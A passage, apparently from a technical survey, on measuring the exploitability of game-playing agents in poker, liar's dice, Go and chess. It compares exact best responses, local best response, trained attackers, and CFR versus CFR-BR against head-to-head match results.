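| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex, 3-by-3 board | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 seconds |
| Abrupt dark Hex, 3-by-3 board | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 seconds |

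In the phantom and dark games, players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to use an occupied cell has to choose another, except in the abrupt versions, where the player loses the turn. The times were measured on a machine with a 24-core processor and 256 gigabytes of memory. OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five games on the same machine.

The program represents a strategy as a list of numbers with one entry for each sequence of actions a player can take, given what that player has observed. The entry is the probability that the player's own choices follow that sequence. If x is the list for seat 1 and y the list for seat 2, the expected score for seat 1 is

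u₁ = xᵀAy

where the matrix A contains the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of any chance events. To find a best response from seat 1, the program multiplies A by y, which gives a value for each of the responder's sequences. It then works backward through the responder's information sets and keeps the best action in each. These are the steps of the tree walk in another form. The lists and the matrix take up about a thousandth of the space of the full tree, and even so the program never stores the whole matrix, but generates parts of it as needed. For liar's dice, where all bids are public, Rudolph and colleagues sped up the payoff calculation with a pass over public states.

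Limit hold'em is close to the largest game for which an exact calculation is possible, and Timbers and colleagues call that calculation "(barely) feasible". They put no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes, at about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, which is far too many for faster computers to make an exact calculation feasible. Johanson calculates that storing a no-limit strategy, with one byte per action, would take 5 × 10¹³⁵ yottabytes, and a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes. In games this large, an exact score is available only for agents simple enough that one can work out their worst case by reasoning, such as one that always folds.

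### Why the score stops separating agents in chess and Go

Exploitability is useful in poker partly because a small improvement in the agent produces a small improvement in the score. If the three-card agent bluffed with 40% of its 1s in seat 1 instead of 50%, a best response would win 0.133 units a game from it in that seat instead of 0.167.

Even with unlimited computation, exploitability can fail as a criterion for choosing between agents in chess and Go. In Go under rules that exclude draws, one of the two seats wins with perfect play. If the agent is deterministic, always making the same move in the same position, a best-responding opponent knows every reply in advance. It only has to find one winning sequence of moves, which it can then repeat in every game. When the agent has the winning seat, such a sequence exists if the agent makes a move that gives up the win in even one position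 the opponent can reach. In the other seat, the agent loses to a best response however well it plays.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a deterministic agent in a game without draws has an exploitability of either 1 or 0, averaged over the two seats. It is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 if the agent makes a mistake that lets a best response win from both seats, and ½ × (−1 + 1) = 0 if it never does. Chess allows draws, and if perfect play leads to one, the exploitability can also be 0.5, when a best response wins from one seat and draws from the other.

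A strong program has an exploitability of 0 only if it avoids mistakes in an enormous number of positions, and a single reachable failure raises its exploitability to 1. In Timbers and colleagues' example, a strong chess agent therefore has the same exploitability as one that always resigns. They conclude that computing exact exploitability in large games of perfect information is neither feasible nor useful.

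Hidden information alone doesn't prevent an all-or-nothing score. Dark Hex has no dice or cards, so a responder who knows a deterministic agent's strategy can work out where all its hidden pieces are. On the 3-by-3 board, where the first player can always win, the agent again scores either 0 or 1. In poker, the random deal makes the score gradual, because a best response has to average over the hands the agent might hold.

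An agent that randomizes its moves can have an exploitability between 0 and 1, even in Go. Suppose a best response can pose 50 difficult problems in a game, the agent fails each one with a probability of 1%, and any failure loses the game. The agent then loses 39% of its games from the winning seat, so its exploitability is 0.39. An agent with a 2% failure rate would have an exploitability of 0.64. The score therefore distinguishes the two agents, but both look very exploitable even though they solve nearly every problem.

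Timbers and colleagues suggest comparing agents in these games by how hard it is to learn to exploit each one, for example by how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win.

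## Estimating the worst case in large games with trained attackers

Nobody can compute an exact best response in chess, Go or no-limit poker. In games of this size, head-to-head play is still the standard measure, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A developer can also estimate the worst case by building an opponent solely to beat the agent.

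As in the exact calculation, the agent stays fixed, which turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. An attacker can then learn by trial and error what works against the agent, without visiting the whole game tree. If the attacker found the best possible policy, that policy would be a best response to the agent.

In practice, learning algorithms usually don't find the best policy against the target agent, so the attacker's average winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. The average winnings of any member of an opponent pool are also a lower bound, but the attacker has adapted specifically to the target.

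### Local best response in poker

For years, the strongest programs for two-player no-limit hold'em relied on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. Their developers solved the smaller game approximately and used the solution to play the full one. Tournaments ranked these programs but didn't measure how much a perfect opponent would win from any of them. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed local best response, a way to estimate that amount with little computation.

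The method plays ordinary games against the target. Like the responder in the exact calculation, it knows the target's strategy but not its cards, and it keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the target might hold. This list is the target's range. A game then proceeds as follows:

1. After each action by the target, the method multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the target would take that action with it. It then rescales the list so that the probabilities add up to 1.
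2. On its own turn, it goes through all the shared cards that could still come and calculates w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again.
3. Folding is worth 0. If the pot is P and calling costs c, calling is worth w × P − (1 − w) × c.
4. For each bet size b, it looks up the chance f that the target would fold, removes the folded hands from the range and recalculates its chance of winning as w′. The bet is worth f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].
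5. It takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose all the cards are out, the pot is 100 chips, nobody has bet this round and w is 40%. Checking is then worth 40 chips. If the target would fold 70% of its range to a bet of 100, and the method would beat one sixth of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 70 + 0.3 × (33.3 − 83.3) = 55 chips, so the method bets. If the target would fold only half of its range and the method would beat a fifth of the rest, the bet is worth 50 + 0.5 × (40 − 80) = 30 chips, so it checks.

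The method is "local" because it looks only one action ahead and assumes both players will check or call for the rest of the game. That assumption is often wrong, but the lower bound is still valid because it comes from the chips the method actually wins.

But a bad forecast can make the bound loose. Lisý and Bowling tested the method on a player that always calls, with both players starting with 200 big blinds. A best response waits until all the cards are dealt and goes all-in with the better half of its hands, which win three quarters of the time. That earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a game. Local best response won only 34, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%, even with cards still to come. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49.

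They then tested competition programs: two versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They also tested a bot named Full Cards, which didn't merge any hands but had solved a game with only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. The table gives local best response's winnings in mbb/g.

| Actions allowed to local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
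|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold and call only | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds only | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Even allowing for sampling error, each of the four competition programs could lose more than 3,180 mbb/g, over four times as much as a player who folds every hand. In the 2016 competition, every match between the top three programs had a margin below 24 mbb/g. The possible losses were therefore more than a hundred times as large as the margins that determined the ranking.

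Slumbot had beaten Act1 in that competition, but local best response won less from Act1 than from Slumbot in three of the four rows. Lisý and Bowling concluded that the method's results and those of direct matches may not predict each other. The figures don't show which program is more exploitable, because they are all lower bounds and Act1 loses three times as much as Slumbot in the third row.

The table also shows how far local best response can fall short of a true best response. Having more options never hurts a best response, yet local best response won less from Slumbot with 56 bet sizes than with two, and much less from both Hyperboreans when it could bet in the early rounds. Against Full Cards, local best response lost 536 mbb/g using the bet sizes that the bot had trained with, although a full best response limited to the same sizes would have won 90. With 56 sizes it won 2,403,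 because the bot handled unfamiliar bets badly. A developer who had run only the test in the second row might have concluded that Full Cards was safe.

The method needs no training, but for every bet it considers, it has to know how the target would respond with each possible hand. Lisý and Bowling needed about half an hour for 1,000 games when the method could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes.

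### Search with a learned evaluation

Assuming that nobody will bet again makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced this assumption with a neural network that learns how positions turn out against the target, and they replaced the one-step look-ahead with a deeper search. They published the method in 2020 as approximate best response and called the 2022 version ISMCTS-BR.

The method borrows its training procedure from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. AlphaZero uses a neural network to guide a search and then trains the network on the search's results. In ISMCTS-BR only the attacker learns, and the target stays fixed. To choose a move, the attacker takes these steps:

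1. It calculates the probability of everything the target might be hiding, given the target's policy and its actions so far. This is the same calculation as the range in local best response.
2. It draws one possibility from these probabilities, such as a particular hand.
3. It plays the game forward from there in simulation. At the attacker's turns, it favours moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. At the target's turns, it draws a move from the target's own policy.
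4. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the result. If the game ends first, the attacker uses the real result.
5. It adds this result to the averages for the moves along the way and starts again from step 2.
6. After a set number of simulations, it chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.

The search keeps its averages by information set, so the attacker can't choose a different move for each hidden hand. After each game, the training adjusts the network to reduce

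(z − v)² − Σ s(m) × log p(m)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the game's actual result and v is the network's prediction of it, while s(m) is the share of simulations in which the search chose move m and p(m) is the probability the network gave to that move. The network thus learns to predict both the outcome and the search's choice, which improves the next search.

The first step matters. If a poker agent raises only with strong hands, an attacker that treats every hand as equally likely after a raise will call far too often. Earlier versions of this kind of search did not draw hidden cards from the correct probabilities, and Timbers and colleagues point out that such searches don't converge to a best response even with unlimited simulations.

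ISMCTS-BR can also attack a target that returns only moves, not move probabilities. The attacker can estimate the probabilities by asking for a move many times in the same situation and counting the answers, or it can train another network to imitate the target. An inaccurate imitation weakens the attack, but the attacker's winnings against the real target are still a valid lower bound on the target's exploitability.

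### Training an exploiter from scratch

A simpler method trains a new neural network, which plays at random to begin with, against the frozen target using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. It uses no search and doesn't need the target's action probabilities. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing no-limit poker agents, includes both this kind of attack and local best response.

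*NashPG* used such attackers, which it calls exploiters, for liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, where computing exact scores is infeasible. The exploiters learn with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which also trained most of the agents in that study. PPO collects a batch of games and makes actions that did better than expected more likely, but it limits how much each update can change the policy so that one lucky batch doesn't ruin it.

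The study trained a new exploiter against each checkpoint for 10,000 updates, using the same network design as the target. With the settings it lists, each update used 64 steps from each of 64 parallel games, or about 41 million steps of play per target. In these games, estimated exploitability and head-to-head play ranked the training methods in broadly the same order. This agreement is encouraging, but a method that is simply better would come out ahead on both measures even if the exploiters missed most of the weaknesses. A stronger test would be to train exploiters the same way in games where exploitability can be computed exactly, and measure how much they miss.

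Holeček and Lisý used shorter training but more attempts. They trained ten PPO attackers for each seat, for 3,000 steps each, and kept the one that won most over 100,000 games. In a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for points, agents trained with their own method, NashDreamer, did no better head-to-head than agents trained with older methods. But the attackers won only about 0.08 per game from agents of the best NashDreamer variant, compared with 0.18 to 0.37 from the older methods' agents. (These figures are averages over the seats. The closest older method varied a lot between training runs, so the smallest gap is uncertain.)

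Exploitability estimates from trained attackers are comparable only between agents that faced the same attack budget. An estimate of 0.08 from a 3,000-step attack and one of 0.20 from a 10,000-step attack may describe equally exploitable agents.

### How much the learned attacker finds

Researchers can measure how much an attack misses by testing it on targets whose exploitability is known. Timbers and colleagues did this in Leduc poker and liar's dice, where the 2020 neural-network version of their attacker recovered about 86% to 97% of the exact NashConv. In limit hold'em, they compared it with local best response against two very simple players. The table gives the share of the exact NashConv that each attack found.

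| Target in limit hold'em | Learned attacker, 2020 | Learned attacker, 2022 | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions at random | 98.9% | 90% | 64.6% |
| Always calls | 69% | 97% | 99.1% |

Local best response does almost perfectly against the player that always calls because it forecasts exactly that behavior. A random player also raises and folds, so the forecast is wrong and the method misses more than a third of the possible winnings. The learned attacker has no such forecast, but its results depend on how well it was trained. Between the two versions, its result fell by nine percentage points against one target and rose by 28 against the other, although neither target had changed.

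Timbers and colleagues also tested the 2022 version against better opponents. They produced these by running an equilibrium-finding algorithm on small versions of Goofspiel and of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. They ran it for only ten rounds so that its strategies still had weaknesses. The attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact NashConv.

These are good results, but they come from small games or from large games with very weak players. Slumbot gives some idea of how a trained attacker does against a strong player in a large game. Timbers and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 version with help from its author, and their attacker won 1,259 mbb/g from it. Local best response had won less from the original, 522 and 763, when it chose freely in all four rounds. But it had won 4,020 with the same two bet sizes when its choices in the first two rounds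 were restricted. If the rebuilt version was about as exploitable as the original, the learned attacker won less than a third of what a perfect opponent would win.

Timbers and colleagues reasonably see their method's generality as an advantage, since it found a large weakness without poker-specific tuning. For a developer judging one poker agent, however, a crude method that used poker knowledge about when to wait gave the more useful answer. The developer can also run both methods and keep the higher figure.

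### The attacks on AlphaZero

Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the attacker can skip the calculation of hidden cards and search in the ordinary way. Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero agents in both games.

In chess, the 2020 attack succeeded against an agent trained for 50,000 steps but failed against agents trained for 100,000 or more. The later agents may no longer have had the weakness, or they may have been too strong for the attacker to learn from its games against them.

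The 2020 attack on Go won by exploiting how points are counted at the end of the game. Human players usually stop when the outcome is clear and agree on which stones are "dead", meaning their owner could not save them. Go programs often use rules that skip this agreement and count every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, a player who stops too early can lose from a position that human players would consider won.

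Whether to count such an exploit depends on what the developer wants to know. It counts under the definition of exploitability, since the attacker made only legal moves and won under the rules of the game. Excluding it would also make it easy to dismiss almost any surprising attack as a technicality. But the exploit reveals little about the agent's skill at the part of Go that players care about, and a simple rule about when to stop might fix it. If the released agent will play under the same scoring rules, opponents can use the exploit. If it will play people who agree on dead stones, the developer should repeat the attack under those rules. In either case, it makes sense to patch the flaw and attack again, since an attacker that has found an easy win is unlikely to find a deeper weakness.

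In the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues compared two AlphaZero agents in Go that had learned to evaluate positions differently. One learned from the final result of each game, and the other from its own estimate 25 moves later. With both using 800 simulations per move, the second agent won 76.75% of their head-to-head games, a lead of 207 Elo points. The attacker won about 40% of its games against the second agent but only about 20% against the first, so the agent that lost head-to-head seemed less exploitable.

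A 40% win rate is an average score of −0.2 per game, and a 20% win rate is −0.6. Exploitability averaged over the seats is never below zero, so neither result gives a useful lower bound on it.

The researchers then changed how the attacker trained. The attacker first faced AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, which made AlphaZero much weaker. Once it had learned to win, it moved on to 10 simulations, then 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. Its win rate against the same agents as in the previous experiment rose to around 90%, a score of 0.8 per game when the maximum is 1.

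Timbers and colleagues use these two agents to argue that a developer who looks only at head-to-head results may release an agent with a dangerous weakness. But if both agents lose about 90% of their games to the better-trained attacker, a developer has little reason to prefer the one that is weaker head-to-head for its worst case. The experiment is better evidence that both agents had a serious weakness and that a first attack can miss it.

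### Why a failed attack proves little

The amount a trained attacker wins is a lower bound on how much the target can lose, however strange the attacker's play looks. The target may still be exploitable when an attack fails, because a different attacker, or the same one trained differently, might find a way to win.

Attackers often win no games early in training. In Go and chess, the only score comes at the end of the game, so if every game is a loss, all the moves look equally bad. Suppose a new attacker beats the target once in 100,000 games. A batch of 2,000 games has only a 2% chance of including a win, so most updates have no win to reinforce. Strong agents cause this problem more often than weak ones, so the attack is most likely to fail where the developer most needs an answer. The series of weakened AlphaZero opponents worked because it gave the attacker wins to learn from.

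An attacker's progress is easier to measure in poker, because it can lose fewer chips than before even if it still loses. But a poor rule of thumb can still lead an attacker to a bad strategy, as it did when local best response lost to Full Cards. Playing more games would only have measured that strategy's results more precisely.

Training may also end before the attacker finds the weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained their attacker for 100,000 learning steps, compared with 800,000 in the original AlphaZero work. It generated games on about 128 specialised chips, while each target's self-play had used 4,000 older ones. A smaller budget is reasonable because beating one fixed opponent should be easier than learning to play well against everyone, but nobody knows in advance how much training is enough.

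These problems make trends hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against successive checkpoints of Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1.0 units per round against a checkpoint with only 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against much later ones. Solly probably became less exploitable, but the attackers' winnings would also have fallen if its weaknesses had only become harder for them to find, as may have happened with AlphaZero in chess.

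Like results within a pool, attackers' winnings therefore can't strictly rank two agents by exploitability. They measure how much a certain kind of attacker, with a certain budget, wins from each agent. That can be useful in itself, since real opponents also have limited budgets, but how convincing it is depends on how hard the developer tried to exploit each agent.

### What to report about an attack

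The result depends so much on the attacker that readers need to know how the attack worked. The attacks in this section differ in ways that a single exploitability figure would not show.

| Attack | Information about the target | Attacker's training | Target's search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisý and Bowling, no-limit hold'em | Action probabilities for every possible hand | None | None |
| Timbers and colleagues, Go | Policy network | 100,000 learning steps | 800 simulations |
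| *NashPG*, three large games | Moves and results | 10,000 updates | None |
| Holeček and Lisý, Goofspiel and Battleship | Moves and results | 3,000 steps, ten attackers per seat | None |

An attacker that can look up the target's move probabilities is more likely to find a weakness than one that sees only its moves, so its failure is more reassuring. But its success may overstate the practical danger if future opponents will see only moves. Evaluators should also report whether the attacker used the target itself or a substitute. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' attacker used AlphaZero's policy network without search to predict replies, because searching would have required 800 simulations per reply. It played the final games against the full agent.

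The compute reported for an attacker should include failed attempts and tuning as well as the final training run. Failing to find an exploit after weeks on a large cluster is stronger evidence of robustness than failing after an afternoon on one machine. The number of training updates alone is a poor measure of compute, because the number of games per update varies between studies.

The number of runs matters because two attackers trained with the same settings can get very different results. A lower bound on exploitability should use the best attacker's result rather than the average. Picking the best result inflates the estimate, as it does when choosing among checkpoints, but the effect is small over the 100,000 games Holeček and Lisý use. With scores of +1 and −1 and ten equally good attackers, it would add only about 0.005 per game. Reports should also distinguish the attacker's training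 runs from the target's. *NashPG* averages over five training runs of each method, which helps in choosing a method, but a developer releasing one checkpoint needs the result for that checkpoint.

A plot of the attacker's winnings during training shows whether they had levelled off or were still rising when training stopped. A rising line means the bound is too low. A flat line doesn't prove that the attack has converged to a best response, since an attacker that never wins also produces one. The curve can also separate agents with the same final score. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues attacked a player that always folds (exact exploitability 1) and a rough approximation of an equilibrium (1.01). The attacker took longer to learn to exploit the approximate equilibrium.

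Finally, an agent that plays with its network alone and the same agent with 800 search simulations per move are different strategies, so an exploit that works on one may fail on the other. The attacker that won all 1,000 of its games against KataGo faced the network without search. The most relevant test for a developer uses the search budget that the released agent will have, and results at several budgets show whether more search removes the weakness or only makes it harder to exploit.

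## Poker and card-game agents measured both ways

Researchers have computed the exact exploitability of several limit hold'em programs that also played in tournaments, so the programs' match results can be compared with their worst cases. Similar comparisons exist for smaller games and for one large card game, where exploitability has to be estimated by training an attacker. The agent with the highest win rate is also the least exploitable in some of these cases but not in others.

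### The 2010 poker competition

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs in two events. In the total-bankroll event, every program played every other, and the one with the highest total winnings won. The instant-runoff event began the same way, but the organisers then removed the program with the lowest total, recalculated the others' winnings without its matches, and repeated this until they had a winner.

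The two events can have different winners. Suppose program A wins 10 mbb/g from program B and 100 from a weak program C, while B wins 300 from C. B averages 145 mbb/g and A averages 55, so B wins the total bankroll event. In the runoff, C drops out first and A then beats B. The runoff therefore rewards programs that avoid losing to strong opponents, and its top entrants usually tried to approximate a Nash equilibrium. The bankroll event also rewards winning as much as possible from weak opponents.

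Johanson and colleagues computed the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition, with help from the programs' authors. They also report each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, with a 95% margin of error.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
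| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

None of the first five programs lost more than 9 mbb/g to Rockhopper, so they look nearly equal in head-to-head play, but their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399. A perfect opponent would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either version of Hyperborean.

The two columns are somewhat related, though. The two programs that lost the most to Rockhopper are among the three most exploitable, and the rank correlation is 0.71 across all seven programs but 0.30 among the first five. Samples this small can't establish much, but match results seem to have separated the good programs from the mediocre ones. They were a weak guide to the order of the good ones, which a developer choosing between finalists needs to know.

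PULPO won the total-bankroll event despite having the second-highest exploitability of the seven agents. Unlike the others, it was not designed to approximate an equilibrium, and it always took the same action in the same situation. Its developers accepted higher exploitability so that it could win more from weak opponents.

It is also unclear how much of PULPO's exploitability a real opponent could have turned into winnings. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could win even 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance. A competitor that can learn only from its own matches is in a much weaker position than a best response.

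### What an agent learns in a smaller game

Like the no-limit programs described earlier, most of these programs learned to play in an abstraction. A common kind ranks the possible hands in each betting round by how strong they are likely to become, then divides them into equal-sized groups called buckets. The agent has to play all the hands in a bucket the same way. With ten buckets per round, limit hold'em shrinks to a game with 57 million information sets, which a single large computer can solve approximately.

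The usual method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). It starts with arbitrary strategies for both seats and plays them against each other over many iterations. After each one, it compares the actions chosen at every decision with the alternatives and shifts probability toward those that would have done better. If π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ are the strategies in iteration t, the average regret of the player in seat 1 after T iterations is

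R₁ = max over π₁′ of (1/T) × Σₜ [ u₁(π₁′, π₂ᵗ) − u₁(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ) ]

A player's average regret is how much more the player would have won per game by using the best single strategy throughout. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) guarantees that both players' average regrets shrink toward zero, but halving the bound on them takes four times as many iterations.

Low regret matters because of a simple connection with exploitability. When one adds the two players' regrets, the scores they actually received cancel, because one player's winnings are the other's losses. Only the best responses' winnings against the players' average strategies remain, so

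exploitability of the average strategies = ½ × (R₁ + R₂)

In an abstraction, however, the maximum in the regret formula covers only strategies that play every hand in a bucket the same way. CFR therefore reduces what an opponent restricted to such strategies could win, but it doesn't limit the winnings of a real opponent, who can tell the hands apart.

At first, an agent's exploitability in the abstract game and in the full game fall together. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) tracked a CFR agent in the ten-bucket abstraction. Its full-game exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then slowly rose to 305, while its exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They repeated the run with 9,000 buckets, keeping the abstract game about the same size by having the agent discard some information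 from earlier rounds. Full-game exploitability fell to 241 mbb/g within the first hour, then rose to 289.

The 2011 study had already found this effect and described it as a form of overfitting, in which an agent keeps improving at the game it trains on but gets worse at the game it will play.

Head-to-head matches between checkpoints would have given a developer no reason to reject the last one. In the ten-bucket abstraction, an earlier checkpoint can't win more from a later one than the later one's exploitability in the abstract game, which keeps shrinking. But the checkpoint from 45 minutes into the run was the least exploitable in the full game.

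A larger abstraction usually makes an agent less exploitable, but this isn't guaranteed. Johanson and colleagues cite a study by Waugh and others, who found in a toy poker game that a finer abstraction can produce a much more exploitable agent. The problem seems rare in limit hold'em, where Johanson and colleagues tried four kinds of abstraction in several sizes and found that exploitability fell as size increased in all four.

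### CFR-BR: a better worst case and worse match results

An agent that sees only buckets of hands can train against an opponent that can tell all hands apart. Johanson and colleagues first tried this in a two-round version of hold'em, which is small enough to solve without abstraction. When both players used the same five-bucket abstraction, CFR produced an agent with an exploitability of 144 mbb/g. When only the agent used the abstraction, its exploitability was 81 mbb/g. With a finer abstraction, the same change reduced exploitability from 103 to 25 mbb/g. Both abstractions therefore allowed much less exploitable agents than ordinary training found.

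In full limit hold'em, storing a learning opponent without abstraction would take 140 terabytes of memory. CFR-BR avoids this by having the opponent play a best response (hence "BR"), which the program can compute in pieces and throw away. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The program draws the first four shared cards at random.
2. For the last two betting rounds, it computes the opponent's best response to the agent's current strategy, with no abstraction and for every possible fifth card.
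3. In the first two rounds, the opponent learns by CFR, because a best response there would require going through all the possible shared cards.
4. The agent, which still sees only buckets, updates its own strategy against this opponent by CFR.

This takes about one gigabyte of memory for the opponent. Because the opponent can exploit any weakness the agent has in the full game, the agent approaches the least exploitable strategy its buckets allow.

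| Abstraction | CFR's exploitability (mbb/g) | CFR-BR's exploitability (mbb/g) | CFR-BR's result against CFR (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten buckets | 305 | 93 | −24 to −26 |
| 9,000 buckets | 289 | 61 | −17 to −19 |

The ranges in the last column cover two versions of each CFR-BR agent, its final strategy and its average strategy over training. The match results are accurate to within 1.2 mbb/g, so the losses are not due to chance. In both cases, a developer would keep the CFR agent if choosing by match results and the CFR-BR agent if choosing by exploitability.

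CFR wins these matches almost by definition. It approximates an equilibrium of the abstract game, and no agent restricted to the same abstraction can beat such an equilibrium on average, so the CFR-BR agent could expect a tie at best. To protect itself from opponents who can tell apart hands that the abstraction puts in the same bucket, CFR-BR has to depart from the abstract equilibrium, which loses chips against an opponent who can't. For example, an opponent with a finer view might notice when the shared cards have made most of the hands in a bucket weak, and bluff then. Calling more often guards against this, but it loses chips against an opponent who cannot time its bluffs that well.

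A match within one abstraction therefore favours CFR. For a fairer test, Johanson and colleagues played the same agents against the 2011 version of Hyperborean, which had trained with CFR in an abstraction 100 times as large. All four agents lost to it, by 7.5 to 39.9 mbb/g, and the CFR agents again lost less than the CFR-BR agents.

Both CFR-BR agents lost to Hyperborean even though they were less exploitable, at 93 and 61 mbb/g compared with Hyperborean's 104. This is the clearest case in the poker results of the more exploitable agent winning, because the exploitability figures are exact and Hyperborean did not share the CFR-BR agents' abstraction.

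With ten buckets, CFR-BR loses about 25 mbb/g to the CFR agent, but its worst-case exploitability is 212 mbb/g lower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the agent will meet an opponent able to find its weaknesses.

Even very crude agents can do well on exploitability when trained with CFR-BR. A CFR-BR agent with only two buckets per round fits on a floppy disk, and its exploitability is 218 mbb/g, lower than that of five of the seven 2010 programs in the table above, including Rockhopper. In Hyperborean's own large abstraction, CFR-BR reduced exploitability from 104 to 41 mbb/g, and the resulting agent was the least exploitable known at the time.

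Trying to win more from weak opponents doesn't always make an agent more exploitable. Polaris, a poker program that played a match against humans in 2008, included strategies trained with slightly altered payoffs. One, called Orange, learned in a game that paid 7% more for every win, which makes an agent more aggressive. Poker players believe that aggressive play, although a mistake in theory, earns more from weak opponents.

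Johanson and colleagues found that Orange had an exploitability of 227 mbb/g in the normal game, while an unaltered strategy from the same abstraction had 235. When they repeated the experiment in a smaller abstraction, a small bonus for winning again lowered exploitability, from 267 to 261. Both differences are small, but the altered payoffs were expected to raise exploitability. They suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that abstraction causes.

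### When the two measures agree on the order

Head-to-head results and exploitability can agree on which agent is better but disagree about how much better it is. This happened when Timbers and colleagues played a Leduc poker agent against a near-equilibrium strategy. The agent had learned with A2C, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm not designed for games with hidden information. Its opponent, which came from a faster variant of CFR called CFR+, had an exploitability within about 0.00001 of zero and was clearly better by both measures. Timbers and colleagues made the same comparison in liar's dice.

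| Game | A2C's loss per game to CFR+ | A2C's NashConv | A2C's exploitability | Loss to CFR+ as a share of exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 0.72 | 4.78 | 2.39 | 30% |
| Liar's dice | 0.655 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 83% |

Dividing by NashConv instead of exploitability would halve the shares in the last column. (For liar's dice, Timbers and colleagues report a share of 87%, a little more than these numbers give.)

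The match result thus shows most of A2C's weakness in liar's dice but less than a third of it in Leduc poker. The payoffs are a likely reason for the difference. A game of liar's dice is either won or lost, and an average score of 0.655 means winning 83% of games, which leaves little more to win. In Leduc poker, a best response can build large pots in the situations that A2C plays badly, while an equilibrium strategy doesn't target those situations.

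In both games, A2C was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. A developer who had seen only the Leduc match might have thought it was a weak but reasonable player.

In the largest comparison of this kind, Rudolph and colleagues trained agents 7,000 times, using seven methods on liar's dice and four board games with hidden moves. They first tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting. In each case, they then trained ten new agents with each of the five settings that gave the lowest exploitability, so that a lucky first run would not make a method look better than it was.

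Three of the methods were general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithms: PPO, which was used to train many of the attackers described earlier, and its relatives PPG and MMD. Researchers had designed the other four for games with hidden information. The general-purpose algorithms had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally exploitable. Among the specialised methods, R-NaD came close to them in some games and NFSP matched them in a few, but PSRO and ESCHER were mostly much more exploitable.

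Rudolph and colleagues then played agents trained with each method against each other and calculated the expected scores exactly, so there was no sampling error. The results were similar, with the general-purpose algorithms matching or beating all the others and again roughly equal to one another.

This is evidence that the two measures can agree, but it is weaker than one might expect from 7,000 runs. Only a small selection of the agents played matches, and the researchers had chosen them for their low exploitability. A developer who chose by win rate might have picked different ones. The methods also differed greatly in quality. In the four board games, a typical PSRO setting in the first round of training produced agents with an exploitability of at least 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and almost any measure would rank such agents last. At the top, where the choice is harder, the general-purpose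 algorithms were so close on both measures that neither gave much of a ranking to compare.

The broad agreement that *NashPG* found in its large games is limited in a different way, because the rival methods' final agents played only against the agent from the paper's own method. Those matches can show whether the new method beats its rivals, but not whether a full round robin would rank them in the same order as exploitability does. In Holeček and Lisý's Battleship study, where all the methods played each other, the two measures disagreed.

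### Selecting parts of an agent by match results

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the search programs, whereas people designed the training methods in the studies so far. The model repeatedly proposed changes to the code, and an automated system kept the versions that scored best in matches across 50 games, without using exploitability as a criterion. The programs played the same opponent until they stopped improving against it, and then the current champion replaced it.

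Each agent combined a general search procedure with three game-specific parts. One suggested moves, and another estimated who was winning. The third, called a resampler, guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the play so far, which gave the search a complete position to look ahead from.

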